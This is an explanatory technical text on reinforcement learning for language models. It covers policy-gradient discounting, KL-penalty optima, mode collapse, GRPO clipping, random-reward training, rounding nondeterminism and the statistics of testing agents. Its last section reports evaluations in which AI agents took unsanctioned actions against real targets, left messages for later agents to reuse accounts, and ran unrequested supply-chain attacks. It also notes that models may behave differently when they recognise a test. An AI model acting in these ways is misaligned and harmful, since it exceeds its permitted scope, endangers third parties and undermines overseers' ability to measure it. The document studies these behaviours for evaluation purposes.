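
Policy gradient programs often discount later rewards by a factor γ per step. The exact gradient of the discounted reward multiplies the update for the decision at step t by γᵗ, so later decisions count for less, but most programs leave this factor out. Nota and Thomas (2019) prove in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function.

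In their example, an agent starts in state 1, where one action ends the episode and the other leads to state 2. There, one action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the better action in each state, controlled by the parameters θ₁ and θ₂. The average updates are

change in θ₁: γ · p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂

change in θ₂: p₁ · p₂(1 − p₂)

Like the updates of contrastive divergence, these updates can't be the slopes of any function unless γ = 1, because the first changes with θ₂ at γ times the rate at which the second changes with θ₁. Training still succeeds in this example because both updates are always positive.

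It fails in their second example, where one parameter controls the choice between actions A and B in every state. In the first state, A gives a reward of 1 and B gives −1. In the next state, A gives −2 but leads to a reward of 100, while B gives 2 but leads to a reward of −100. The total reward is 99 for always choosing A and −99 for always choosing B. With γ = 0, which counts only immediate rewards, the discounted objective depends only on the first decision and also favours A.

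If p is the probability of A, the first decision contributes 2p(1 − p) to the update and the second contributes −4p(1 − p). The correct formula would give the second contribution a weight of zero, but the program gives it full weight. The total is therefore negative, and training approaches the policy that always chooses B, which is the worst possible policy by either measure. Nota and Thomas say that similar examples exist for γ = 0.99 or higher if the task is long enough.

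All eight algorithms that Nota and Thomas reviewed in a popular software library omit the factor, and only one of the eight accompanying papers mentions this. The algorithms have still worked well in practice, for reasons that remain unclear. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted reward. This fits the first example, where the discrepancy disappears as γ approaches 1. The October 2026 revision of Nota and Thomas's paper clarifies that the proof does not cover complete algorithms such as PPO, described below, which optimises a separate function on each batch of data.

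### The exact optimum for language models

A language model trained only for reward could drift into ungrammatical text that happens to score well. Designers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the model before reinforcement learning. The objective is

average reward under π − β · KL(π, π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model's distribution over answers and β sets the strength of the penalty.

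The best possible policy for this objective has an exact formula:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, write the KL divergence as an average over π and collect the terms. The objective then equals β·log Z − β·KL(π, π\*). Since Z does not depend on π, the maximum is at π = π\*. The calculation is the one behind variational inference, with the reference model as the prior and exp(R/β) in place of the likelihood. The power distribution from the previous section is the special case in which the reward is the log-probability of the text under the reference model.

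Suppose the reference model gives a right answer with probability 0.1 and a wrong answer with probability 0.9, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At β = 0.5, the right answer has a weight of 0.1·e² = 0.74 and the wrong answer has a weight of 0.9, so the right answer's probability at the optimum is 0.74/(0.74 + 0.9) = 45 per cent. At β = 0.1, the right answer's weight is 0.1·e¹⁰ = 2,203, and its probability is 99.96 per cent.

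We can use this formula to check whether a change after reinforcement learning is what the designers asked for or a departure from it.

### Where diversity is lost

Models often give less varied answers after reinforcement learning. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the objective causes this loss of variety. The abstract of the conference version says this holds "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used".

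The argument is convincing when good answers have slightly different rewards. If the reference model gives two answers the same probability, the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum is exp(ΔR/β), where ΔR is the difference in reward. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better answer about 10⁴³ times as probable, so even a perfect optimiser would produce only that answer.

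*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to prove the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents collapse. The proof uses the same formula to show that every answer with a nonzero reference probability keeps a nonzero probability at the optimum. The probabilities do stay nonzero, but a user will never see an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³.

The case is weaker when all correct answers earn the same reward, as in most mathematics training. Equal rewards cancel in the ratio of two answers' probabilities, so the optimum keeps the ratio from the reference model, whatever the value of β. If the reference model gives probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01 to two correct answers, A and B, and 0.9 to a wrong one, A is still nine times as probable as B at the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure of diversity because the rare answer stays rare. But the imbalance was already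 in the reference model, so the objective can't explain why training makes it worse.

Their experiment suggests that training does make it worse. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random number, either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either. Across several values of β and several seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the numbers. Most settled on 1, which was more likely under the untrained model, so a few presumably settled on 2. When rewards are equal, the exact optimum can never favour the answer that is less likely under the reference model, so any runs that settled on 2 did not reach it.

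The updates themselves can cause such a collapse. In the example with answers A and B, suppose each of the three answers has its own adjustable score, and training follows the exact policy gradient in very small steps, without a KL penalty. An answer's score changes in proportion to its current probability times its advantage, so at first A's score rises nine times as fast as B's. By the time the model is right 99 per cent of the time, A is about 240 times as probable as B. At that point, a batch of 16 sampled answers would contain B only about 6 per cent of the time, so sampling would also add noise. A KL penalty would eventually restore the ratio of nine, but its effect is proportional to β, and training may stop long before then. Real language models share weights between answers, so the numbers will differ.

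*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes collapse to the objective, but to a different part of it. It argues that maximising the average reward pushes towards collapse and that the KL penalty only opposes this. For unequal rewards, this agrees with the formula. For equal rewards, every mixture of right answers has the same average reward, so maximising it allows collapse without requiring it. The online essay *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* instead attributes collapse to the update rule and proposes an alternative that gives each action only a finite amount of reinforcement. This explanation fits the calculation with A and B better.

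GX-Chen and colleagues propose correcting the target by raising the reward of rare good answers until all good answers are equally probable at the optimum. In the example with β = 0.1, answer B would need an extra reward of 0.1·log(9) ≈ 0.22. With this change, many runs on the number task produced 1 and 2 about equally often. This result does not show which explanation is right, because a higher reward for the rarer answer would also counteract a collapse caused by the updates.

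The benefit was less clear when a chat model was tested on creative questions. The average number of clearly distinct answers was 4.01 before training, 3.96 after ordinary training with GRPO, and 4.14 and 4.62 after training with two versions of the new method. Each average has a standard error of about 0.25. A measure of how much the answers differed in meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193 after ordinary training, and neither version of the new method improved on that.

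### Clipping, groups and answer length

The exact policy gradient requires fresh samples after every update, and generating text is slow. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) therefore makes several updates on the same batch and limits how far they can move the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) adapts PPO to language models. For each question it samples a group of answers, and the advantage of an answer is

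A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then maximises, averaged over the answers,

(1/length) · Σ min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

minus a KL penalty. The sum runs over the answer's tokens, and r is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the program sampled it. At the first update r equals 1, provided the sampling and training programs compute the same probabilities. The clip function replaces any value of r outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer limit.

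If an answer has a positive advantage, the formula stops rewarding increases in a token's probability once r exceeds 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches this limit at 0.012, and one at 0.5 reaches it at 0.6. A token at 0.9 can never reach it, because the limit would be 1.08. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that clipping therefore permits larger absolute increases for tokens that are already fairly probable.

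Dividing by the standard deviation changes the relative weight of questions. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and each question has a group of ten answers. If five are right, the standard deviation is 0.5 and every advantage is +1 or −1. If only one is right, the standard deviation is 0.3, so the right answer has an advantage of 3 and each wrong answer has −0.33. The mean size of the advantages is 0.6 for this hard question and 1 for the balanced one. Without the division, the means would be 0.18 and 0.5. The division therefore gives the hard question more relative weight than the average-reward objective would, though still less than the balanced question. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, says that very easy and very hard questions get larger advantages than evenly balanced ones, which is true of the rare outcome but not of the average.

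If p is the chance of answering a question correctly, the average-reward objective is the sum of p over the questions. For very large groups, the normalised updates instead follow exactly the gradient of the sum of 2·arcsin(√p). Both sums increase with p, so they have the same optimum when a model can answer every question perfectly. Their optima can differ when improving on some questions makes the model worse on others.

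Dividing by the length also makes training discourage long wrong answers less than short ones. If two wrong answers have an advantage of −1, each token gets a penalty of 0.01 in a 100-token answer but only 0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Among right answers, the same division favours short ones. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) warns that the weaker penalty on long wrong answers can make wrong answers progressively longer. Some of the increase in length that developers saw as accuracy rose may therefore come from this division, though they often took it as a sign of better reasoning.

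The paper proposes a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, which drops both divisions, and reports that models then need fewer tokens. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports the explanation with a simpler training method. Models trained this way on both right and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than models trained only on right answers. At least some results obtained with GRPO hold under the correction. When *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) used Dr. GRPO to repeat a comparison of training on right and on wrong answers, the trends stayed the same.

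### Penalties with the wrong gradient

The KL penalty can also differ from the one in the objective. A program estimates KL(π, π_ref) by sampling answers from π and averaging log π(y) − log π_ref(y). This estimate is correct on average, but *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) shows that differentiating it automatically does not usually give the gradient of the KL divergence.

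When the software differentiates the penalty, it treats the sampled answers as fixed, even though changing the weights also changes which answers the model would produce. With the simple estimate, the only term left to differentiate is log π(y), whose gradient averages to zero over the model's own answers. The penalty therefore has no effect on training on average, even though its value looks correct on a chart.

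GRPO normally uses another estimate, the average of

π_ref(y)/π(y) − log( π_ref(y)/π(y) ) − 1

This estimate is also correct on average and is never negative. Differentiating it with the answers fixed gives (1 − π_ref(y)/π(y)) · ∇log π(y). Averaged over answers sampled from π, this is the gradient of KL(π_ref, π) rather than KL(π, π_ref). GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may have used the reversed divergence by accident.

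The reversed penalty has a different optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues derive it as β·π_ref(y)/(Λ − R(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to one. For the earlier example, with a right answer at 0.1 and a wrong one at 0.9, the probability of the right answer at the optimum is:

| β | Intended penalty | Reversed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45% | 59% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 91% |

A designer who chose β from the first formula would get a more accurate model than expected at β = 0.5 and a less accurate one at β = 0.1. The reversed penalty has a stronger effect when an answer is about to disappear. If the wrong answer's probability has fallen to 0.001, the reversed penalty pushes it back up about 99 times as hard on average. But the push occurs only when the program samples that answer, about once in 1,000 attempts, so it is rare and large. Reversing the penalty does not help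 with rare right answers, because answers with equal rewards keep their ratio under both formulas.

### Training on random rewards

If rewards are random, the policy gradient is zero on average, so training should change the model in no consistent direction. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards*, using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. Each answer received a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4 per cent. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding answers that matched a wrong answer raised it by 24.1.

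Accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 percentage points whether the probability of a reward was 0.1, 30 or 70 per cent. With a probability of zero, nothing changed, as expected. But the effect depended on the model, and Llama and OLMo 2 models mostly gained little or got worse.

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping. Random rewards push a token's probability up and down equally often, but clipping removes some of the pushes. With ε = 0.2, a token that starts at a probability of 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08, which it can never reach, so clipping removes none of its upward pushes. If its probability falls below the lower limit of 0.72, clipping removes further downward pushes but keeps the upward ones. Overall, training favours what the model already tended to write.

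One such tendency in this model, writing Python code, was useful. Before training, 65 per cent of its answers contained code, which it could not run. Answers with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, and answers without it 28.0 per cent. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6 per cent. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift alone would have added about 10 points, or roughly half the gain. Making the model begin every answer with a sentence saying it would use Python added 15 points without any training.

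Shao and colleagues tested the role of clipping by switching it off, either directly or by making only one update per batch. Accuracy then no longer improved reliably. However, the runs without clipping differed greatly between seeds, and some reached high accuracy by chance, so comparing a few runs gives only weak evidence. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of the paper, but present clipping as the explanation in the February 2026 version.

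In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer the rival explanation that the model had seen the test problems before. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6 per cent of the problems word for word and answered 53.6 per cent correctly. Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8 per cent and answered 2.4 per cent correctly. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, the Qwen model completed none and answered 2 per cent correctly.

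The size of the gains fits this pattern. The model could complete 20 per cent of the problems from the 2024 AIME competition and none from 2025. In the experiments of Shao and colleagues, random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 test, while every reward that did not use correct answers changed the 2025 score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. These numbers are imprecise because each test has only 30 problems.

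Part of the gain may also come from a low starting point. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained model did much worse in the official chat format, and that most of the apparent improvement only restored the accuracy it had without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make the related criticism that gains from reinforcement learning should at least exceed those from better prompting alone.

Wu and colleagues then trained and tested the model on randomly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorised. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards made training unstable without a reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly damaged the model. They conclude that contamination, rather than general mathematical ability, explains the original result. Ruling out mathematical ability is the less secure part of this conclusion, because long arithmetic expressions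 are not only newer to the model than competition problems but also a different kind of problem, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other.

Contamination and clipping are also compatible, because each could explain something the other does not. Clipping could explain why random rewards strengthen the model's preference for familiar text, and memorised solutions could explain why that stronger preference improves the score.

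*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) later examined the model that Shao and colleagues had trained on misleading rewards, and found signs of both memorisation and a more general change. It links the model's gains on MATH-500 to memorised problems. The model also improved marginally on LiveMathBench, although it got no better at completing partial problems there. It improved on the same LiveMathBench questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which suggests that training had made its solutions more orderly. The newer Qwen3-8B showed the same signs of contamination as the older model, while Llama and OLMo showed none.

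*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes a third position, that the bias from clipping is too small to carry a signal and that strong models from other families can also gain from random rewards. The review considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. A better test would train models with and without clipping, measure each on old and new problems, and repeat every combination with enough seeds to separate any effect of clipping from the large differences between runs.

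## Numerical differences between nominally identical runs

Most of the differences between runs described so far come from random choices, but rounding in the computer's arithmetic also causes differences. Even at a temperature of zero, where a language model always takes the most probable next token rather than drawing one at random, the same model can give different answers to the same prompt.

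### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps a limited number of significant digits and an exponent. The processor rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. For example, 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1, but (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because 0.1 is too small to change 10²⁰ at the usual precision.

Language models usually calculate in BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.008. FP16 also has 16 bits but spaces its numbers eight times as finely, so the next number after 1 is about 1.001. In exchange, its largest number is only about 66,000. FP32 uses 32 bits and is far more precise than either.

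Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes differences between identical text-generation runs to the number of requests the server processes together, which changes the order in which numbers are added. It disputes the common explanation that graphics processors do many additions at once and the order depends on which finishes first. Some training operations do work this way, but the ones that generate text normally don't, and repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gives exactly the same result every time.

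Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. When the server is busy, each processor core handles the whole sum for one request. It adds 0.4 to 100, rounds 100.4 to 100, and still has 100 after the other two additions. When the server is quiet, the program splits each sum between two cores so that fewer sit idle. One core adds 100 and 0.4, which rounds to 100, and the other adds 0.4 and 0.4 to get 0.8. Adding the two results gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. The result for one request can therefore depend on how many other requests the server is handling, even though their contents don't enter the sum.

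### From a rounding error to a different text

Such small errors matter when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an example in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent in one run. In another run, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65 per cent against 46.64 per cent for "know".

A single rounding step can explain this. The model gives each token a score, and the token's probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart. Lowering the score of "know" by 0.125 turns the first run's probabilities almost exactly into the second's. Once the runs choose different words, the rest of the text can differ too.

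Thinking Machines Lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, at temperature zero, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

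Yuan and colleagues measured how much this affects test scores. They ran four models, always taking the most probable token, in 12 setups that combined two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. The table shows the standard deviation across setups on AIME 2024 for a model that reasons at length (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B) and one that answers more directly (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct). The figures for length are averages over the problems.

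| Model and measure | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model, accuracy (points) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| Reasoning model, answer length (tokens) | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| Direct model, accuracy (points) | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct model, answer length (tokens) | 211 | 48 | 0 |

On a 30-problem test, 9.15 points is less than three problems. On the larger MATH500, the reasoning model's standard deviation in BF16 was only 1.04 points, although more than 90 per cent of its responses diverged at some point, so either many of the diverging responses reached the same result or gains and losses cancelled out.

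Once a model is trained, rounding seems to make its results vary between runs, with little consistent shift in either direction. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, sampled 32 answers to each AIME 2024 problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy was 29.9 per cent in BF16, 30.9 in FP16 and 28.4 in FP32, so it did not consistently rise with precision.

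### Making answers repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab removed the variation by rewriting three operations so that the order of additions no longer depends on the batch. The hardest to rewrite was attention, in which the model combines information from earlier tokens. Ordinary software might split a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250 one time and a different number of parts another time. The new version always uses a fixed part size, such as 256, which gives three full parts and a last part with the remaining 232 tokens. With these changes, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical.

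Making runs repeatable slows them down. A model with 8 billion parameters took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short answers with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes another implementation of the same method, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports an overhead of about 34 per cent for that implementation.

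*LLM-42* (2026) generates text with the fast software, then checks the tokens and goes back where the check fails. This adds work only for requests that need repeatable answers. *Detent* (2026) claims nearly ordinary speed for a batch-invariant system.

A fixed order of additions doesn't guarantee the same result on a different processor or with a new software version. Higher precision helps in these cases because it makes all rounding errors smaller. Yuan and colleagues found that only 2.2 per cent of the reasoning model's answers on MATH500 diverged across the 12 setups in FP32. But FP32 needs about twice the memory and time of BF16. As a compromise, they stored the weights in 16 bits and calculated in 32, which used 34 per cent less memory than full FP32 and kept the share of diverging answers below 3.4 per cent.

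### When rounding shifts the training

Rounding can do more damage in reinforcement learning, where its effects feed back into the weights. Developers usually generate answers with one program, built for speed, and update the weights with another. The two programs load the same weights but calculate differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) pointed out that this turns on-policy training into off-policy training, because the policy that generates the answers is no longer the one being updated.

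Suppose the training program gives tokens A and B a probability of 0.50 each, while the generating program gives A 0.51 and B 0.49. Both tokens lead to equally good answers with an advantage of 1, so training should not favour either. If one parameter sets the log-odds of A, every sampled A pushes it up by 0.5 and every sampled B pushes it down by 0.5. The average push towards A is 0.51 × 0.5 − 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.01. The generating program then receives the new weights, but if its rounding still makes A more likely than it is in the training program, the parameter will keep rising on average.

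Subtracting the average reward for the question doesn't prevent this. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) explain in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that an answer already going well tends to have a positive advantage whichever token comes next, and one that contains an error tends to have a negative advantage.

Importance weighting corrects the push by multiplying each update by the ratio of the training program's probability to the generating program's. In the example, the weights are 0.50/0.51 for A and 0.50/0.49 for B, which make the average push exactly zero again.

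The correct weight for a whole answer is the product of these ratios over all its tokens, which can vary widely. If the two programs disagree by about 1 per cent per token, independently and in random directions, the product for a 10,000-token answer will be off by a factor of more than 7 about one time in 20. A few answers can then dominate an update. Most methods therefore cap the weights or discard answers with large weights, which brings back some bias. Weighting each token separately reduces the variation, but it does not correct for the earlier tokens also having come from the wrong distribution.

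### Collapse, and the case for FP16

Thinking Machines Lab trained a model without a correction and saw its reward collapse partway through. Training went smoothly with importance weights, or without them when the generating and training programs gave exactly the same probabilities. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, the workshop version of Yao and colleagues' work, reports that capping each token's weight stabilises training even when the generating program rounds very coarsely. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Speed Kills Stability*, proposed a correction applied to whole answers rather than individual tokens.

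Qi and colleagues compared these methods on 1,460 mathematics problems that the untrained model solved between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. Because the model could already solve every problem some of the time, a reliable method should bring its training accuracy close to 100 per cent. Where the table gives two figures, they come from different software frameworks.

| Training | Highest accuracy (%) | What happened |
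|---|---|---|
| BF16, no correction | 73 and 84 | Collapsed |
| BF16, capped weights per token | 82 and 88 | Collapsed |
| BF16, weights per answer, large ones discarded | 95 | Stable but slow |
| FP16 | 99 | Stable |

Switching both programs to FP16 made the disagreement over whole answers about 24 times smaller. It also avoided an extra calculation, required by existing corrections, that Qi and colleagues estimate adds 25 per cent to the computation needed for training. They acknowledge that FP16's limited range could cause overflows in extremely large models.

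Importance weights make the update correct for the training program's policy, but users receive text from the generating program, and the model parameters that are best for one may not be best for the other. On AIME 2024, the stable BF16 method reached 34 per cent and FP16 reached 39. Qi and colleagues attribute the difference to this mismatch. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, argue that the generating program's policy should be the objective.

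### Follow-up work in 2026

Training can collapse for many reasons, so *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect of mismatch between the generating and training programs. It compares vLLM, a standard generating program, with VeXact, one whose probabilities match the training program's bit for bit. In a test with a 30-billion-parameter model, the reward on AIME 2024 problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067 with vLLM but reached 0.534 with VeXact. A smaller model showed the same pattern with three seeds under GRPO. Capping the weights per token and also rejecting answers with a large total disagreement gave results close to VeXact's.

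The 30-billion-parameter model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks. A tiny rounding difference can change which sub-networks the router picks. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that this greatly increases the number of extreme disagreements between the training and generating programs. In one trained model, they divided the training program's probability for each token by the generating program's. The ratio averaged 7, but its square averaged 9.2 million, so a few tokens could dominate an exact correction for the mismatch.

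They also noticed that the usual cap mainly affects tokens the model is unsure about. If the odds differ by a factor of 2, the importance weight is 1.9 when the training program gives the token a probability of 0.1, but only 1.01 when it gives 0.99. Capping the odds ratio instead treats both tokens alike. In their tests on three mixture-of-experts models, this gave the highest average score across five mathematics benchmarks.

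Better arithmetic may not be enough to prevent collapse. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that FP16 did not prevent it in the paper's test. It argues that optimisation makes the mismatch grow, and proposes adjusting the learning rate during training.

Li and colleagues offer a partial reconciliation by separating the mismatch caused by rounding from the mismatch caused by old weights. Many systems save time by generating answers with old weights while training continues. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the mismatch from rounding stayed roughly constant, while the mismatch from old weights grew with each update. However, these runs lasted only 40 steps, and Qi and colleagues saw the mismatch grow before collapse in much longer runs.

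The two sources also need different corrections. Score centering subtracts the average push that the mismatch causes, which is 0.01 in the example with tokens A and B. Li and colleagues tested it on a small model that learned number puzzles. Normal training reached 46.5 per cent accuracy. When the generating program used coarse 8-bit numbers, accuracy was 26.4 per cent without a correction and 46.5 per cent with score centering. When the program kept its initial weights throughout, score centering reached only 12.2 per cent, and adding importance weights raised accuracy to 32.0 per cent.

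### What repeatability is good for

If a system is repeatable, an auditor with the same weights, software, hardware, prompt and seed can reproduce its answer exactly, and an engineer can replay a failure to find its cause. Any difference between two such runs comes from a fault or an unrecorded change. With repeatable software and fixed seeds, Anthropic's engineers could have told the 2025 bug from ordinary variation as soon as one prompt gave two different answers.

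Repeatable software can still sample at any temperature. An auditor can run 100 seeds to see the range of answers, then reproduce any one of them. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference on the grounds that variability is essential to language models, but repeatable software can preserve that variability.

A repeatable model can still be unpredictable. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 50.1 and 49.9 per cent. At temperature zero, a repeatable system always picks the first when given exactly the same prompt. Adding a comma to the prompt changes the calculations, probably by much more than rounding does, and may reverse the choice. An auditor who runs one prompt a thousand times on such a system therefore learns no more about similar prompts than from running it once.

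## Testing systems whose behaviour varies from run to run

When a system draws its output at random, a single test run shows only one possible output. To predict how the system will behave in use, a tester has to estimate the share of uses in which it fails. The same applies to software that always gives the same output for the same input, because its users supply different inputs.

Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, reject the view that statistics can't be applied to deterministic programs. A program may always fail on certain inputs and never on others. If those inputs make up 2 per cent of what users enter, the program fails in 2 per cent of uses, although nothing inside it is random.

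Predicting which inputs will fail may be impossible in practice. One example is a program that repeats the calculation x ← λ(1 − x²) − 1. With λ = 2, a tiny difference in the starting value roughly doubles at each step, so starting values that differ only in the 16th decimal place give unrelated results after 50 or 60 steps. A tester therefore needs to measure how often a language model fails across prompts, even if the model always gives the same output for the same prompt.

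### What a clean test rules out

A system with a failure rate of p passes 1,000 independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. At p = 0.3 per cent this is about 5 per cent, so 1,000 clean trials rule out higher rates at 95 per cent confidence. They don't rule out a rate of 0.3 per cent, which would mean about 3,000 failures in a million uses. In general, n clean trials rule out rates above about 3/n at the same confidence. To rule out more than one failure per million uses, a tester would need about three million clean trials.

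The 95 per cent is a property of the test. If a laboratory ran it on 100 systems that each fail 0.3 per cent of the time, about five would pass.

Small error rates also build up over a long task. An agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps. If it has a 1 per cent chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent.

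Both calculations assume that the trials or steps are independent, meaning that a failure in one doesn't change the probability of failure in the others. That often isn't true. A tester might get 1,000 trials by running 10 prompts 100 times each. If the outcome depends almost entirely on the prompt, the test has effectively covered only ten cases, and a clean result is compatible with failure on as many as 26 per cent of prompts.

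If an agent makes errors at 1 per cent of steps and the errors are independent, 63 per cent of 100-step tasks will contain at least one. If the errors are dependent, fewer tasks may be affected. The agent might make an error at every step of one task in 100 and none in the other 99, in which case only 1 per cent of tasks contain an error. An agent may also notice an error and correct it, so the error rate per step is a poor substitute for counting failed tasks.

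### Rates from tests of AI agents in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published a failure rate of this kind in August 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge. The testers had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI found no evidence that these actions caused real-world harm.

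The overall rate of 8 per cent describes none of the seven models tested. Of the 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The ranges in the table are 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated as if the runs were independent.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
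| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |

The five other models had about nine runs each. Nine runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above 28 per cent, so the test gives little reason to think that any one of these models is safer than Mythos 5.

The runs also were not independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained line of activity. The uncertainty is therefore greater than the table shows, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts.

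In September, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that language models simulated the whole environment, so no action could reach a real target. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people's systems depend on. Nobody had asked the tested models for one. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

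The number of runs determines whether chance could explain the gap between Astra and Sol. If each model had 48 runs, those percentages would mean 14 attacks versus 3, and two equally prone models would show a gap that large less than one time in 100. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is weaker because that model had fewer test cases. AISI's technical report, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), adds that some runs used up their budget early in an attack. Longer runs might have produced higher rates, so each rate applies to a particular budget as well as a particular model.

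A failure rate also applies only to the kind of task on which it was measured. In a simulation with 54,218 of its own coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol did. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 (0.06 per cent) for Astra and 73 (0.13 per cent) for Sol. If the flags are independent, that gap is also larger than chance would normally produce. Astra therefore seems to fail less often than Sol on ordinary coding work but more often in simulated cyber tests, so the rate from one kind of task can't be used as an estimate for the other.

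When failures are this rare, the grader's errors also matter. If an automated grader wrongly flagged one harmless task in 2,000, it would produce 27 flags in a test of this size even for a model that never misbehaved.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which AISI regards as the main limitation of its September results. Anthropic tested two newer Claude models in a simulation of a cybersecurity incident that had involved Mythos 5, and both took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5 had. They took these actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, so the measured rate could be too high for real conditions. If a model behaved better whenever it noticed a test, the measured rate would be too low. More runs narrow the confidence interval but correct neither error, because the difference between the test and ordinary use is systematic.

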